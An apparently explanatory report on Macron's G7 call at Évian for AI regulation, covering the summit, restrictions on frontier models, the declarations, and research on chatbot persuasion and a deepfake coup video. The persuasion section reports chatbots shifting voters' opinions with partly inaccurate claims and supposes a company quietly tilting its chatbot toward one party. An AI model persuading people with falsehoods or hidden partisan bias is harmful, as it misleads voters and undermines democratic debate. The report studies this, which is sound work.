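# Macron's call at the June 2026 Évian G7 for AI regulation to protect democracies

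## The Évian summit and its session on artificial intelligence

On 17 June 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, closed the annual G7 summit with a call for international regulation of artificial intelligence to protect democracies. The G7 is an informal group of seven rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Macron hosted the summit in Évian-les-Bains, a spa town on the French shore of Lake Geneva. Earlier that afternoon, he and the other leaders had a working lunch with the heads of a dozen AI companies, including the three whose models were then drawing the most attention from governments.

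### What the G7 and its host can do

The G7 first met in 1975 and has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Its leaders adopt declarations by consensus, but these are not legally binding, so a government that ignores one risks only the displeasure of the other members. Leaders can, however, assign work to people who answer to them. At Évian they agreed to have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how the most advanced AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as techpartner.news reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

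G7 members have a fairly good record of keeping their promises, according to scores from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), by one of the group's researchers, puts compliance with past commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91% and the American score 84%. These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers score each government on wording it approved, and a promise to continue discussing something is easy to keep.

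The G7 presidency passes to a different member each year. France took it over on 1 January 2026, seven years after its last turn, and holds it until the end of December; the United States follows in 2027. According to the French government's press kit for the digital ministers' meeting, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the presidency gives France a central role in setting the group's priorities and coordinating talks among members throughout the year. Macron's priority was reducing global economic imbalances, so AI was one of several subjects at Évian and not the main one. The press kit's calendar shows work continuing from July to December, which gave Macron about six months after the summit to advance his proposals.

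A host also draws up the guest list, though guests can refuse. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, declined his invitation, as Behram (2026) noted in *The Company They Keep*, a study of who came to Évian and why. The host chairs the meetings and speaks to the press afterwards. A plan the host announces to the press remains the host country's own until the other governments accept it, though it is easily mistaken for a joint one.

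### What the digital ministers had prepared

France's limits as G7 chair were already apparent in the spring. Officials from the members' digital ministries held four rounds of talks between February and May, one remotely and three in Paris. Their ministers then met on 29 May at the French finance ministry, with Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI and digital affairs, presiding. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, represented the United States, and Henna Virkkunen represented the European Commission. France also included Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland for part of the day, which the French government presented as an important innovation of its presidency.

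The four agenda items were safe AI, wider use of AI in the economy, the resilience of the digital sector, and the protection of minors online. The protection of minors was the easiest item, and the ministers backed a common set of principles for a safer digital space for them. Le Hénanff said afterwards that these principles would leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", though they have no legal force. On the economy, the ministers approved a shared vocabulary for describing how open an AI model is, and a tool that small firms can use to judge whether they are ready to use AI.

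Energy was the hardest topic to agree on. France wanted members to look at the whole environmental cost of computing, including water, metals and electronic waste. The Americans had reservations, and Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributed the weaker wording to them. The final text discusses electricity supply and pressure on grids at length, but the ministers merely "note" the presidency's efforts on the French survey of good practice. Le Hénanff conceded that it would be "highly ambitious" to expect precise action from Washington, CP24 reported in *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). She counted it as progress that the Americans had agreed the subject needed discussing, which they had not accepted when the talks began.

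The part on safe AI is the most relevant to Macron's later theme. The French press kit called it fundamental that members recognise two kinds of misuse: using AI to help with cyberattacks and weapons, and using AI-generated content to spread disinformation. The G7 (2026) ministers' declaration covers cyberattacks and weapons but does not mention disinformation by name. The ministers wrote instead of preventing the use of AI-generated content "to deceive and defraud", and planned further expert talks on how to detect such content. They also commended the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

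The main declaration does not contain the word "democracy" either, although the French had held a ministerial event on protecting democracy in the age of social media the day before. Seventeen days before the summit opened, France had agreement on children and partial agreement on the dangers of AI, but nothing in the main text tied AI to the health of democracies, so Macron would have to make that connection himself.

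### Frontier models

Much of the talk at Évian was about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model within months as better ones come out.

In June 2026 the most prominent examples were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. They were reputed to have an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to Euronews (2026). A bank can use this ability to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but criminals can also use it to find those flaws first. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (The National, 2026) reported that Anthropic had developed Mythos for defenders, but that cybersecurity experts thought it could greatly strengthen attacks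 on the banks it was meant to protect. Kirton wrote that the release of Mythos had shocked every G7 leader by exposing how vulnerable their military, government and private systems were.

A second shock came five days before the lunch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models and the company switched them off for everyone. The order caused much of the tension at the lunch, but France had planned the session before anyone in Évian knew that the newest American models would be unavailable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026), which drew on a guest list from the French presidential office, appeared early on 12 June, the day Anthropic cut off access.

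### The lunch of 17 June

The official theme was how to ensure a safe, rapid and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence, according to *Sommet du G7 d'Évian* (2026), the Élysée's account of the day. The wording accommodates both those who worry about the risks of AI and those who worry that their economies will be slow to adopt it. The lunch began at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes, according to *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) gives its length as more than two hours.

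Macron presided over the summit. Trump brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The other G7 leaders present were Keir Starmer of the United Kingdom, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Giorgia Meloni of Italy, Mark Carney of Canada and Takaichi Sanae of Japan. Ursula von der Leyen represented the European Commission.

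France had also invited five partner countries: Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Macron calls the G7 and these five countries together the "G7+". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued at the session that the use of technology should rest on inclusivity, security and the public good, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *G7 Summit* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea similarly said that AI "should not be a privilege for a limited group", in the wording of IANS's *Lee Jae Myung Highlights Energy Supply Chain Resilience at G7 Summit* (2026).

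The evidence that some other guests attended is weaker. The G7 Research Group's *List of business leaders participating in the working lunch* (2026), which despite its title lists politicians and heads of international bodies, includes the presidents of Brazil, Egypt and Kenya and the leaders of Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. It dates from 13 June, two days before the summit opened, and for Japan it names Shigeru Ishiba, who was no longer prime minister. The list is weak evidence of who attended the lunch, though it gives a fair idea of whom France expected.

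The companies' participation is better documented. Three attended as makers of frontier models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, represented by its chief executive, Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, represented by Demis Hassabis; and Anthropic, represented by Dario Amodei. Two more large American firms attended: Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, represented by its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang; and the business-software company Salesforce, represented by Marc Benioff.

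The remaining seven companies were smaller, and France had evidently chosen them by country. Arthur Mensch came for France's Mistral, Aidan Gomez for Canada's Cohere and Victor Riparbelli for Britain's Synthesia. The heads of Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn and Japan's Sakana AI also attended, so every G7 country had at least one company represented. The seventh company was India's Sarvam AI. The National had expected its founder Vivek Raghavan, but IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026) reports that another co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, attended instead.

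That makes twelve companies, as many as the Japanese ministry listed. Politico counted eleven chief executives, perhaps because it left out Wang, who does not run Meta.

The seating attracted almost as much comment as the talk. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Benioff, so Amodei was across the table from Trump, whose government had just restricted his products. Altman met many of the heads of state one-to-one. He, Amodei and Wang each posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or chancellor would usually sit. Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded from this that the companies were now "the equivalent of nation-states".

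The executives had no part in adopting the summit's declarations. The US government had shown the previous week how quickly it could order a company's best product off the market. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

### Why the format was unusual

Still, company heads do not normally attend G7 summits. Business usually reaches the G7 through the Business 7, an association of employers' federations that negotiate a joint list of recommendations and press the leaders to adopt them. At Évian, individual companies met the leaders directly in a formal summit session on a single subject. According to Kirton, that had happened only once before, at Deauville in 2011, when another French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, brought in the leaders of the internet industry.

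AI had been on the G7's agenda before, and Italy gave it a whole session in 2024. For Behram, the new element was that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended the same G7 summit for the first time. Macron invited Altman personally. Behram saw this as a shift by the G7 from treating the companies as something to regulate to courting them as partners.

Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, thought this was a good thing. He argued that no G7 leader is an expert on AI or knows much about its latest advances. The executives could tell Trump that the United States could not secure its own networks or stay ahead of China without its allies' help, a message he might not accept from Macron or Merz. They also had a commercial reason to want common rules, since the alternative was a different set in every country and possibly in every American state. The argument is plausible,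 but it also means that the leaders were learning about the risks of frontier models partly from the people who sell them, and the companies' interest in uniform rules doesn't mean they want strict ones.

### What is known of the discussion

Reporters could not attend, so everything known about the conversation comes from participants or people who spoke for them. Politico relied on interviews and summaries from five people present and on one participant's detailed notes. The Japanese ministry published only Takaichi's remarks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told journalists afterwards that there was a "coalescing" around an international forum on AI standards. He may well be right, but he was not a neutral source, because OpenAI's chief executive had proposed the forum in the session.

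The accounts agree on the main subjects, which were common standards for testing frontier models, keeping AI available to people around the world, and children's safety online. China came up several times. Amodei told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", by which he meant that democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments. Takaichi said that frontier AI posed serious risks and that finance, telecommunications and electricity needed protection from cyberattacks. Trump mentioned an uncle who had been an engineer at MIT and digressed to the recent ceasefire with Iran.

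The leaders were careful about the suspension of Anthropic's models, which newspapers had covered heavily for five days. Mensch told Politico that the suspension "wasn't addressed head-on" and that the discussion had turned instead to how far countries depend on one another's supply chains. Participants hardly mentioned to the press the harm that AI might do to elections or public debate.

The session produced no binding commitments, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Gomez told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something," in a report WOKV published as *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Later that afternoon, Macron told the press what he thought was needed.

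## What Macron said, and what the G7 agreed

Macron's closing press conference lasted nearly an hour, according to Euronews. He began with the war in Ukraine, then covered the Middle East, development finance, Ebola, cancer, economic imbalances and critical minerals before turning to digital technology. The official English translation of his opening statement, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), has three paragraphs on the subject. They cover children, then AI-made content, then frontier models, and the meaning of "democracies" changes from one paragraph to another.

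### The statement in order

Macron started with protecting children online, which he presented as the first result of the lunch. He said agreement was growing, from Canada and Britain to the European Union and Brazil, and praised Australia, which was not at the summit, as a pioneer. Several of the governments present had already finalised laws. The leaders had adopted a statement on the need to act and on platform accountability, and Modi had confirmed that India would join the effort.

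Macron said that the G7 consisted of liberal democracies with developed economies, and that the G7+ brought in "other democracies" that shared its approach to protecting children. The G7+ included Egypt, which is hard to describe as a democracy. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi has governed the country since 2014, the year after he led the army's removal of an elected president. Macron then proposed a body for democracies but never explained which countries would qualify.

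Macron then discussed marking, which means attaching a visible label or machine-readable signal to content to show that AI made or altered it. He said "several of us" had stressed the importance of marking and of better regulating AI. He promised to push for action at European level because of "the impact that this issue has on our democracies".

Shortly afterwards, in the sentence that became the day's news, Macron said that everyone wanted innovation, computing capacity, data centres and the gains that AI could bring to productivity and health, but that political and business leaders could no longer ignore its "impact on our democracies and our societies". He concluded that the need for regulation had become clear and that governments must meet it internationally. He said they had made a start with the Global Partnership on AI but now had to go further. France and Canada launched the partnership,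 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts it in Paris.

Macron's last topic was frontier models, which he wanted better regulated to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He added that "a lack of cooperation between democracies" could not be the answer. Over the coming months, he said, a number of democracies would build a platform for setting common standards and sharing security information. Ministers would meet in September to finalise the work, and several leaders would also meet. He finished by claiming "broad consensus" that international cooperation was necessary.

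### What he meant by regulation

DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) is typical of how news agencies presented the statement. The word "global" overstates what Macron proposed. He asked for international regulation, but the forum he proposed was for democracies and would exclude China, one of the world's two leading AI powers.

"Rules" may also be too strong a word. *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP carried by Médias24, quoted Macron as wanting to "mieux réguler" AI. The verb *réguler* can mean to steer something or keep it in check, whereas *réglementer* is the usual word for making formal rules. Macron mentioned common standards, but no treaty, regulator or penalty.

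A standard is an agreed way of doing or measuring something, such as a test of how much a model helps someone trying to break into a bank's network. Developers can follow a standard voluntarily, and it becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it. The European Union would need to change little to make one binding, because its law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, already requires developers to evaluate and test their most capable models, as Politico noted. The United States had no comparable federal law, so the same standard would depend on companies following it voluntarily or on new legislation.

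Macron defined the platform just as loosely. In the official translation, it is for "a number of democracies". Reuters, in a video script published as Atlas News' *X066-FRANCIA DECLARACIONES MACRON G7* (2026), translated the same passage as "a kind of platform" among "some democracies", and Politico's version was "a couple of democracies". Macron did not say how many democracies would join, which ones, or what the criteria would be. He also did not mention a budget or a secretariat, or explain what would happen if a member ignored the standards.

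### The harms and the remedies

Macron named four problems, though the last is more an obstacle to solving the other three than a harm caused by AI. The table lists each problem with the measure he sought and where he expected governments to act.

| Problem Macron named | Measure he sought | Where governments would act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to children online | National laws and accountability for platforms | Each country, with the G7+ as a common front |
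| AI's effects on democracies and societies | Marking of AI content and better regulation of AI | The European Union for marking; an unspecified international level for regulation |
| Frontier models reaching authoritarian regimes, or people who threaten cybersecurity or society | Better regulation of those models through common standards | The planned platform of democracies, after a ministerial meeting in September |
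| Democracies failing to cooperate on frontier models | Shared standards and shared information on security | The same platform |

Macron was most specific about children, where laws already existed and the leaders had a text to show. On frontier models, he had a forum and a date but little idea yet of what the forum would do. He was least specific about democracy. He said AI was having an impact, but gave no example of an election it had affected, no figure and no account of how the damage happens. His remark about marking came closest to explaining this, since a listener could infer from it that people mistake AI-made content for the real thing and that this is bad for public debate.

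The case for international regulation depends on three further claims that Macron did not argue for. The first is that unmarked AI content reaches many citizens and changes what they believe or whom they trust. The second is that marking it would undo some of that effect, even though the people most eager to deceive have the least reason to label their work. The third is that common rules would work better than national ones, perhaps because content crosses borders. All three may be true, and a summit's closing statement is not the place for a detailed review of the evidence.

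His case on frontier models is easier to follow. If a model can find software weaknesses faster than defenders can repair them, it matters a great deal who can use it, and countries that share banks and networks have good reason to share their defences. This argument is about security between states, and it would be just as strong if AI had no effect on elections or public debate.

Macron used "our democracies" to mean democratic life within a country when he spoke of marking, and a group of allied states with rivals outside it when he spoke of frontier models. The platform, his most developed proposal, served democracies in the second sense. Even if it did that well, voters could remain as exposed to fabricated videos as before.

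Even as a security proposal, it has conflicting aims, because keeping models from hostile governments means restricting access and helping allies defend themselves means widening it. Someone has to decide who gets access. The US government's June directive to Anthropic had just limited it to American nationals, whereas Macron wanted to extend it to the democracies.

### His answers to reporters

As soon as reporters could ask about the June directive, one asked Macron whether France and the other G7 members had pressed Trump to restore access to Anthropic's models. Macron replied that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

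He also appealed to Washington's commercial interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, Reuters, 2026). He expected progress within weeks, but France would put more money into its own AI industry in case none came. He kept the criticism friendly, saying at the same press conference that he had "always trusted President Trump" (*Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*, Arab News, 2026).

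In one answer, Macron said "our relevant agencies must first cooperate" so that governments could deal with each other smoothly on security and cybersecurity. Agencies can do that quietly and without any new law. It is a sensible first step, but it falls far short of the regulation he had called for a few minutes earlier and would not affect the content that citizens see.

### Nine declarations, none of them on AI

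The leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian, all of them unanimously. In the order in which Macron listed them, they cover:

- geopolitical issues
- the fight against cancer
- an outbreak of Bundibugyo Ebola
- international partnerships
- supply chains for critical minerals
- balanced and durable growth
- migrant smuggling
- drug trafficking
- a safer digital space for minors

No declaration is devoted to AI, though two of the texts, on growth and on minors, contain passages about it. None commits the members to regulating frontier models. The leaders were more concrete about minerals, where they agreed. Macron said the minerals declaration came with 195 projects worth €64 billion in joint investment.

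The main passage on frontier models is a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). Citing the rapid advance of these models, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors "to further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including those in the financial sector. The ministers are to consider the implications for productivity and labour markets, and to include financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies in the discussion. The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks on cybersecurity, to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate".

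The leaders asked for further discussion, without requesting a report or setting a deadline. This is a weaker request than the one in the news. Stargardter and techpartner.news both reported that the leaders had tasked officials with an assessment, which normally ends in a document with findings. The leaders also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another within "existing G7 groups", and mentioned no new platform.

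Parts of the same declaration relate loosely to some of Macron's other concerns. The leaders promised to keep exchanging views about critical technologies and "the risk of technology leakage", which could cover a frontier model ending up in the wrong hands, although the sentence is about supply chains and does not mention AI. They also called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but in a passage about energy and fertiliser, so it would be a mistake to read it as a rebuke to Washington over the June directive, issued five days earlier.

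Macron spoke of a united G7+, but only three of the five partner countries, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, supported the growth declaration, which contains the paragraph on frontier models. Brazil and India are not on its list of supporters. Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France divided the summit's results into nine texts so that each partner could choose which to support. The growth declaration deals mostly with trade imbalances, so the absence of Brazil and India probably has little to do with AI.

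All five did support the minors declaration, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which also contains the leaders' wording on AI-made content. The leaders want children to be able to tell authentic content from synthetic, and they "support ongoing efforts by the industry" to improve the technical means for this. They encourage dialogue while governments and companies continue to explore approaches. Marking AI-made content is therefore voluntary for companies in this text, and its purpose is to help children. The leaders did not connect marking to democracy in that passage, whereas Macron did that afternoon.

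### How broad the consensus was

Macron said that "several of us" supported marking and better regulation of AI. He claimed "broad consensus" only on the need for international cooperation, a modest claim that the accounts of people at the lunch support. But he also said of the platform, "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", which is harder to confirm.

Attendees came away with the idea of common standards for the makers of frontier models. Riparbelli of Synthesia told Politico that standards would probably have the "highest impact" and be the most realistic thing to agree on. Lehane and Gomez also sensed agreement, and Lehane thought it extended to an international forum. Von der Leyen called on Europe and the United States to work together on AI.

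They could agree on the word "forum", but they may not all have had the same one in mind. According to Newsday, Altman wanted one that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", provides impartial expert analysis of capabilities and risks, and gives nations a place to cooperate. Macron wanted a forum for democracies. Globally accepted standards would eventually require China to take part or at least be willing to listen, but several people at the lunch favored cooperation partly because it would keep China at bay.

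Mensch of Mistral had a different worry. He told Politico that a company can become "unassailable" in other countries by owning and enforcing standards, and that American firms tend to offer to set the standards at home and export them. Mistral competes with those firms, so he has an interest in saying so. His point is still a good one, because most of the West's frontier laboratories are American, and those who write a standard usually know best how to meet it. Macron did not address this in his statement.

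Trump's support was warm but unspecific. He called the lunch a "great meeting on AI", according to Politico. At his own press conference, he said that AI was "both great and could be bad" and that "we have to be very careful", Euronews reported, and he stressed that the United States was ahead of China. He did not endorse common standards or a platform in those remarks, and a platform on frontier models would have little to regulate without the American government.

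The Japanese Foreign Ministry's account of the lunch does not mention an agreed platform or common standards either, but it covers only what Takaichi said, so the omission proves little. She promoted Japan's own arrangements, pointing to its leadership of the Hiroshima process and its plan to host an AI summit.

Even on children, where agreement was strongest, the leaders differed about method. Meloni warned after the summit that young people could easily get around social media bans and that the burden might then fall on families. She did not oppose bans, but she thought holding the platforms accountable was more important.

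Timing could explain the gap between Macron's statement and the declarations. Negotiators had spent months preparing the texts, and the AI lunch was the last session of the summit, so an idea that won support there on 17 June had little chance of getting into a document released the same day. But the threat from frontier models was not new in June, and France had planned a session on AI well in advance. If the members had wanted a declaration on AI, their negotiators could have drafted one in the spring.

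According to Chatham House, France built the agenda to avoid every subject on which the United States would not engage or would take a position unacceptable to the other six, including broad governance of digital technology, climate change and the future of the trading system. If so, AI regulation was absent from the declarations because Macron had chosen not to seek agreement on it, and he raised it instead at a press conference, where he didn't need the other leaders' agreement. This explanation fits the record better than timing alone does, although both probably played a part.

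### Two verdicts on the result

Chatham House, a London research institute, published its assessment on 19 June. It judged that France had achieved as much as anyone could have expected from the summit, but that this fell well short of what the world needed. It said the declaration on minors consisted mostly of calls for "essentially voluntary" action by industry, and it put "discuss" in quotation marks when reporting that finance ministers would discuss AI. It found that the leaders had not addressed the need for stronger public guardrails on AI development or the wish of many countries to control how American and Chinese digital products are used on their territory. However, it thought the other six members and the partner countries would welcome the AI executives' apparent support for closer cooperation.

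It also suggested that France could instead have drafted extra declarations outside the G7's name, for the other six members and the partner countries to sign without the United States. These could have included the regulation Macron wanted, but the signatories would have been promising to regulate models made mostly in a country that had not signed. Trump might also have taken offence, at a summit where the main goal was to get his agreement on Ukraine. France preferred to keep the United States in the talks.

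Writing for the G7 Research Group in Toronto, Bitter (2026) reached a more favourable verdict in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. By Bitter's count, 47% of the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis in 2025 concerned digital matters, after a rise at every summit since 2009. The share fell at Évian, which Bitter attributed largely to the number of commitments on other subjects and to the year's wars and economic troubles. He argued that the substance of the digital commitments "more than compensated" for their reduced quantity.

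Bitter's evidence for that is mixed. He is right that a working session with the heads of the leading AI companies was a serious effort, and that inviting a company from every member country showed how little the others wanted to depend on the United States. He also cites reports of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies abroad access to advanced American models, but this was still under discussion. He writes that the leaders unanimously agreed to common standards for assessing AI models, but the words he quotes come from the minors declaration, where the leaders describe such standards as helpful for evaluating the "impact on minors' safety". They did not agree at Évian to common standards for testing frontier models in general, so the substance on frontier AI is limited to the requests in the growth declaration, and those requests did not impress Chatham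 House.

Other assessments fall between the two. In *The G7 Leaders' Summit in France* (2026), published by Ifri, a French institute of international relations, Céline Pajon judged the summit a success for Macron overall. On AI, she saw only the "initial contours" of a governance framework, and she warned that Trump's unpredictability could undo the leaders' promises. The Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, thought Évian showed the G7 adapting to its circumstances without breaking fundamentally with earlier summits.

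Macron told reporters that France would use ministerial meetings during the rest of its G7 presidency to complete the work on AI. A voluntary declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. Before then, assessments of the summit dealt with access, sovereignty and guardrails. Macron had given very little detail to support his claim that AI was already affecting democracies, and neither Chatham House nor Bitter examined it.

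## The evidence that AI harms democratic debate

AI could damage democratic debate in at least four ways. Chatbots can change voters' minds, and fabricated images and videos can convince people that invented events happened. Automated accounts can pose as ordinary citizens and make an unusual opinion look common. People who know about these practices may stop trusting genuine reports. Researchers have used large randomised experiments to measure how persuasive chatbots are. The French evidence for the other three harms consists mostly of individual cases, official counts and opinion polls.

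### Persuasion by chatbots

Two large studies of chatbots and political opinion came out in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, chatted for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. On average, the chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points.

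Much of the persuasion came from facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to supply evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, although personalised propaganda is one of the most common fears about AI in politics.

The models' evidence was often wrong. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But falsehood itself did not seem to make the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up produced more false claims and persuaded people no better.

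The *Nature* study, by Lin and colleagues, dealt with candidates instead of policies. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger on opponents. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in roughly six minutes. In Massachusetts, the shift on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits, presumably because voters had thought less about psychedelics than about the presidential candidates.

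Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so telling people they are dealing with a machine is not enough to protect them from its arguments.

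A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared how persuasive AI and humans were in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2.

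The AI kept its advantage even after the debaters were coached on the AI that had beaten them, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants were very bad at telling which claims were true, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had lied.

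In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by less than 7 pence. So the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said in a survey. But the sum was tiny, and the researchers found no effect when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

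Opinions also drifted back, as the follow-up surveys found.

| Experiment | Subject | Average shift straight after the conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British policy issues | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, as described by Vargiu and Nai | Harris or Trump | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
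| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British policy issues | 12.9 points among those who answered again | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

These are strong results from careful experiments, but they come from overlapping research teams. The two Hackenburg papers share a lead author and several co-authors, and Science Media Centre Spain noted that the *Science* and *Nature* teams also shared authors.

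In the United States, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message written by AI. The finding on tailoring more or less matches the *Science* result, but the finding on interaction does not, because Hackenburg and colleagues found a chat 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. If Argyle and colleagues are right, AI contributes to propaganda mainly by making ordinary messages cheaper to write.

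### What a few points would mean in an election

The scale used in the experiments measures how strongly a person leans, so a shift of three points does not mean that a candidate gains 3% of the vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably vote as before. The effect also applies only to people who have had the conversation, and most of it fades.

As a rough calculation, suppose that one voter in ten talks to a partisan chatbot a month before polling day, that it moves them three points toward its candidate, and that a third of the shift survives. Those voters end up one point closer to the candidate, which averages a tenth of a point across the whole electorate. If points on the scale turned directly into votes, the candidate would gain 40,000 votes in an electorate of 40 million. The margin would change by 80,000, since the other side would lose the same number. That could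 decide a very close election but would not change the result of most others, and the calculation assumes that the opposing campaign has no chatbot of its own.

One voter in ten is also a generous assumption. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so a conversation with a chatbot may well be more persuasive than an advertisement. But advertisements reach people who haven't sought them out, while a chatbot can persuade only those willing to discuss politics with it, and participants in the British experiments were paid to take part. In the 2026 study the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

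Hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics. A company that made its chatbot lean slightly towards one party would not have to find voters or pay them to listen, and it could try to persuade them again each time they came back. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models will argue for. They did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and they leave this question for future research. If the effects accumulate, my rough calculation above would be too low.

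### The fabricated coup in Paris

In December 2025 a video on Facebook appeared to show a journalist reporting a military coup in France. Abo Marq (2025) explained in *France's Macron Upset With Facebook* that the journalist's channel, "Live 24", did not exist. AI had generated the whole scene, including the flashing police lights and the Eiffel Tower in the background.

After a fake video about a coup spread on Facebook, an African head of state wrote to Macron: "Mr. President, what is going on with you? I am very worried." Macron told the story at an event in Marseille, and heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that he had laughed at first. By then Facebook users had played the video twelve million times. Facebook refused to block it, saying it did not break the terms of use. Macron called for new French and European laws that would make it possible to remove false content that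 obviously endangers public safety.

Macron also spoke of growing foreign influence on political debate. The video came from abroad, but its maker was a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who had learnt the techniques online. News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video* says he posted it on TikTok on 9 December and it moved from there to Facebook. A teenager could therefore make a video at little cost that might once have required a television studio.

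Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) puts the video's views at more than 12 million, and a press report collected in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) puts them at 13 million. These figures count plays, so they don't measure how many people watched the video, how many of them lived in France or how many believed it. People in Paris could see for themselves that there was no coup. The OECD's incident monitor reasonably classes the video as a case of actual harm because it spread widely and caused alarm, but no election was under way and nobody has shown that it changed a French voter's mind.

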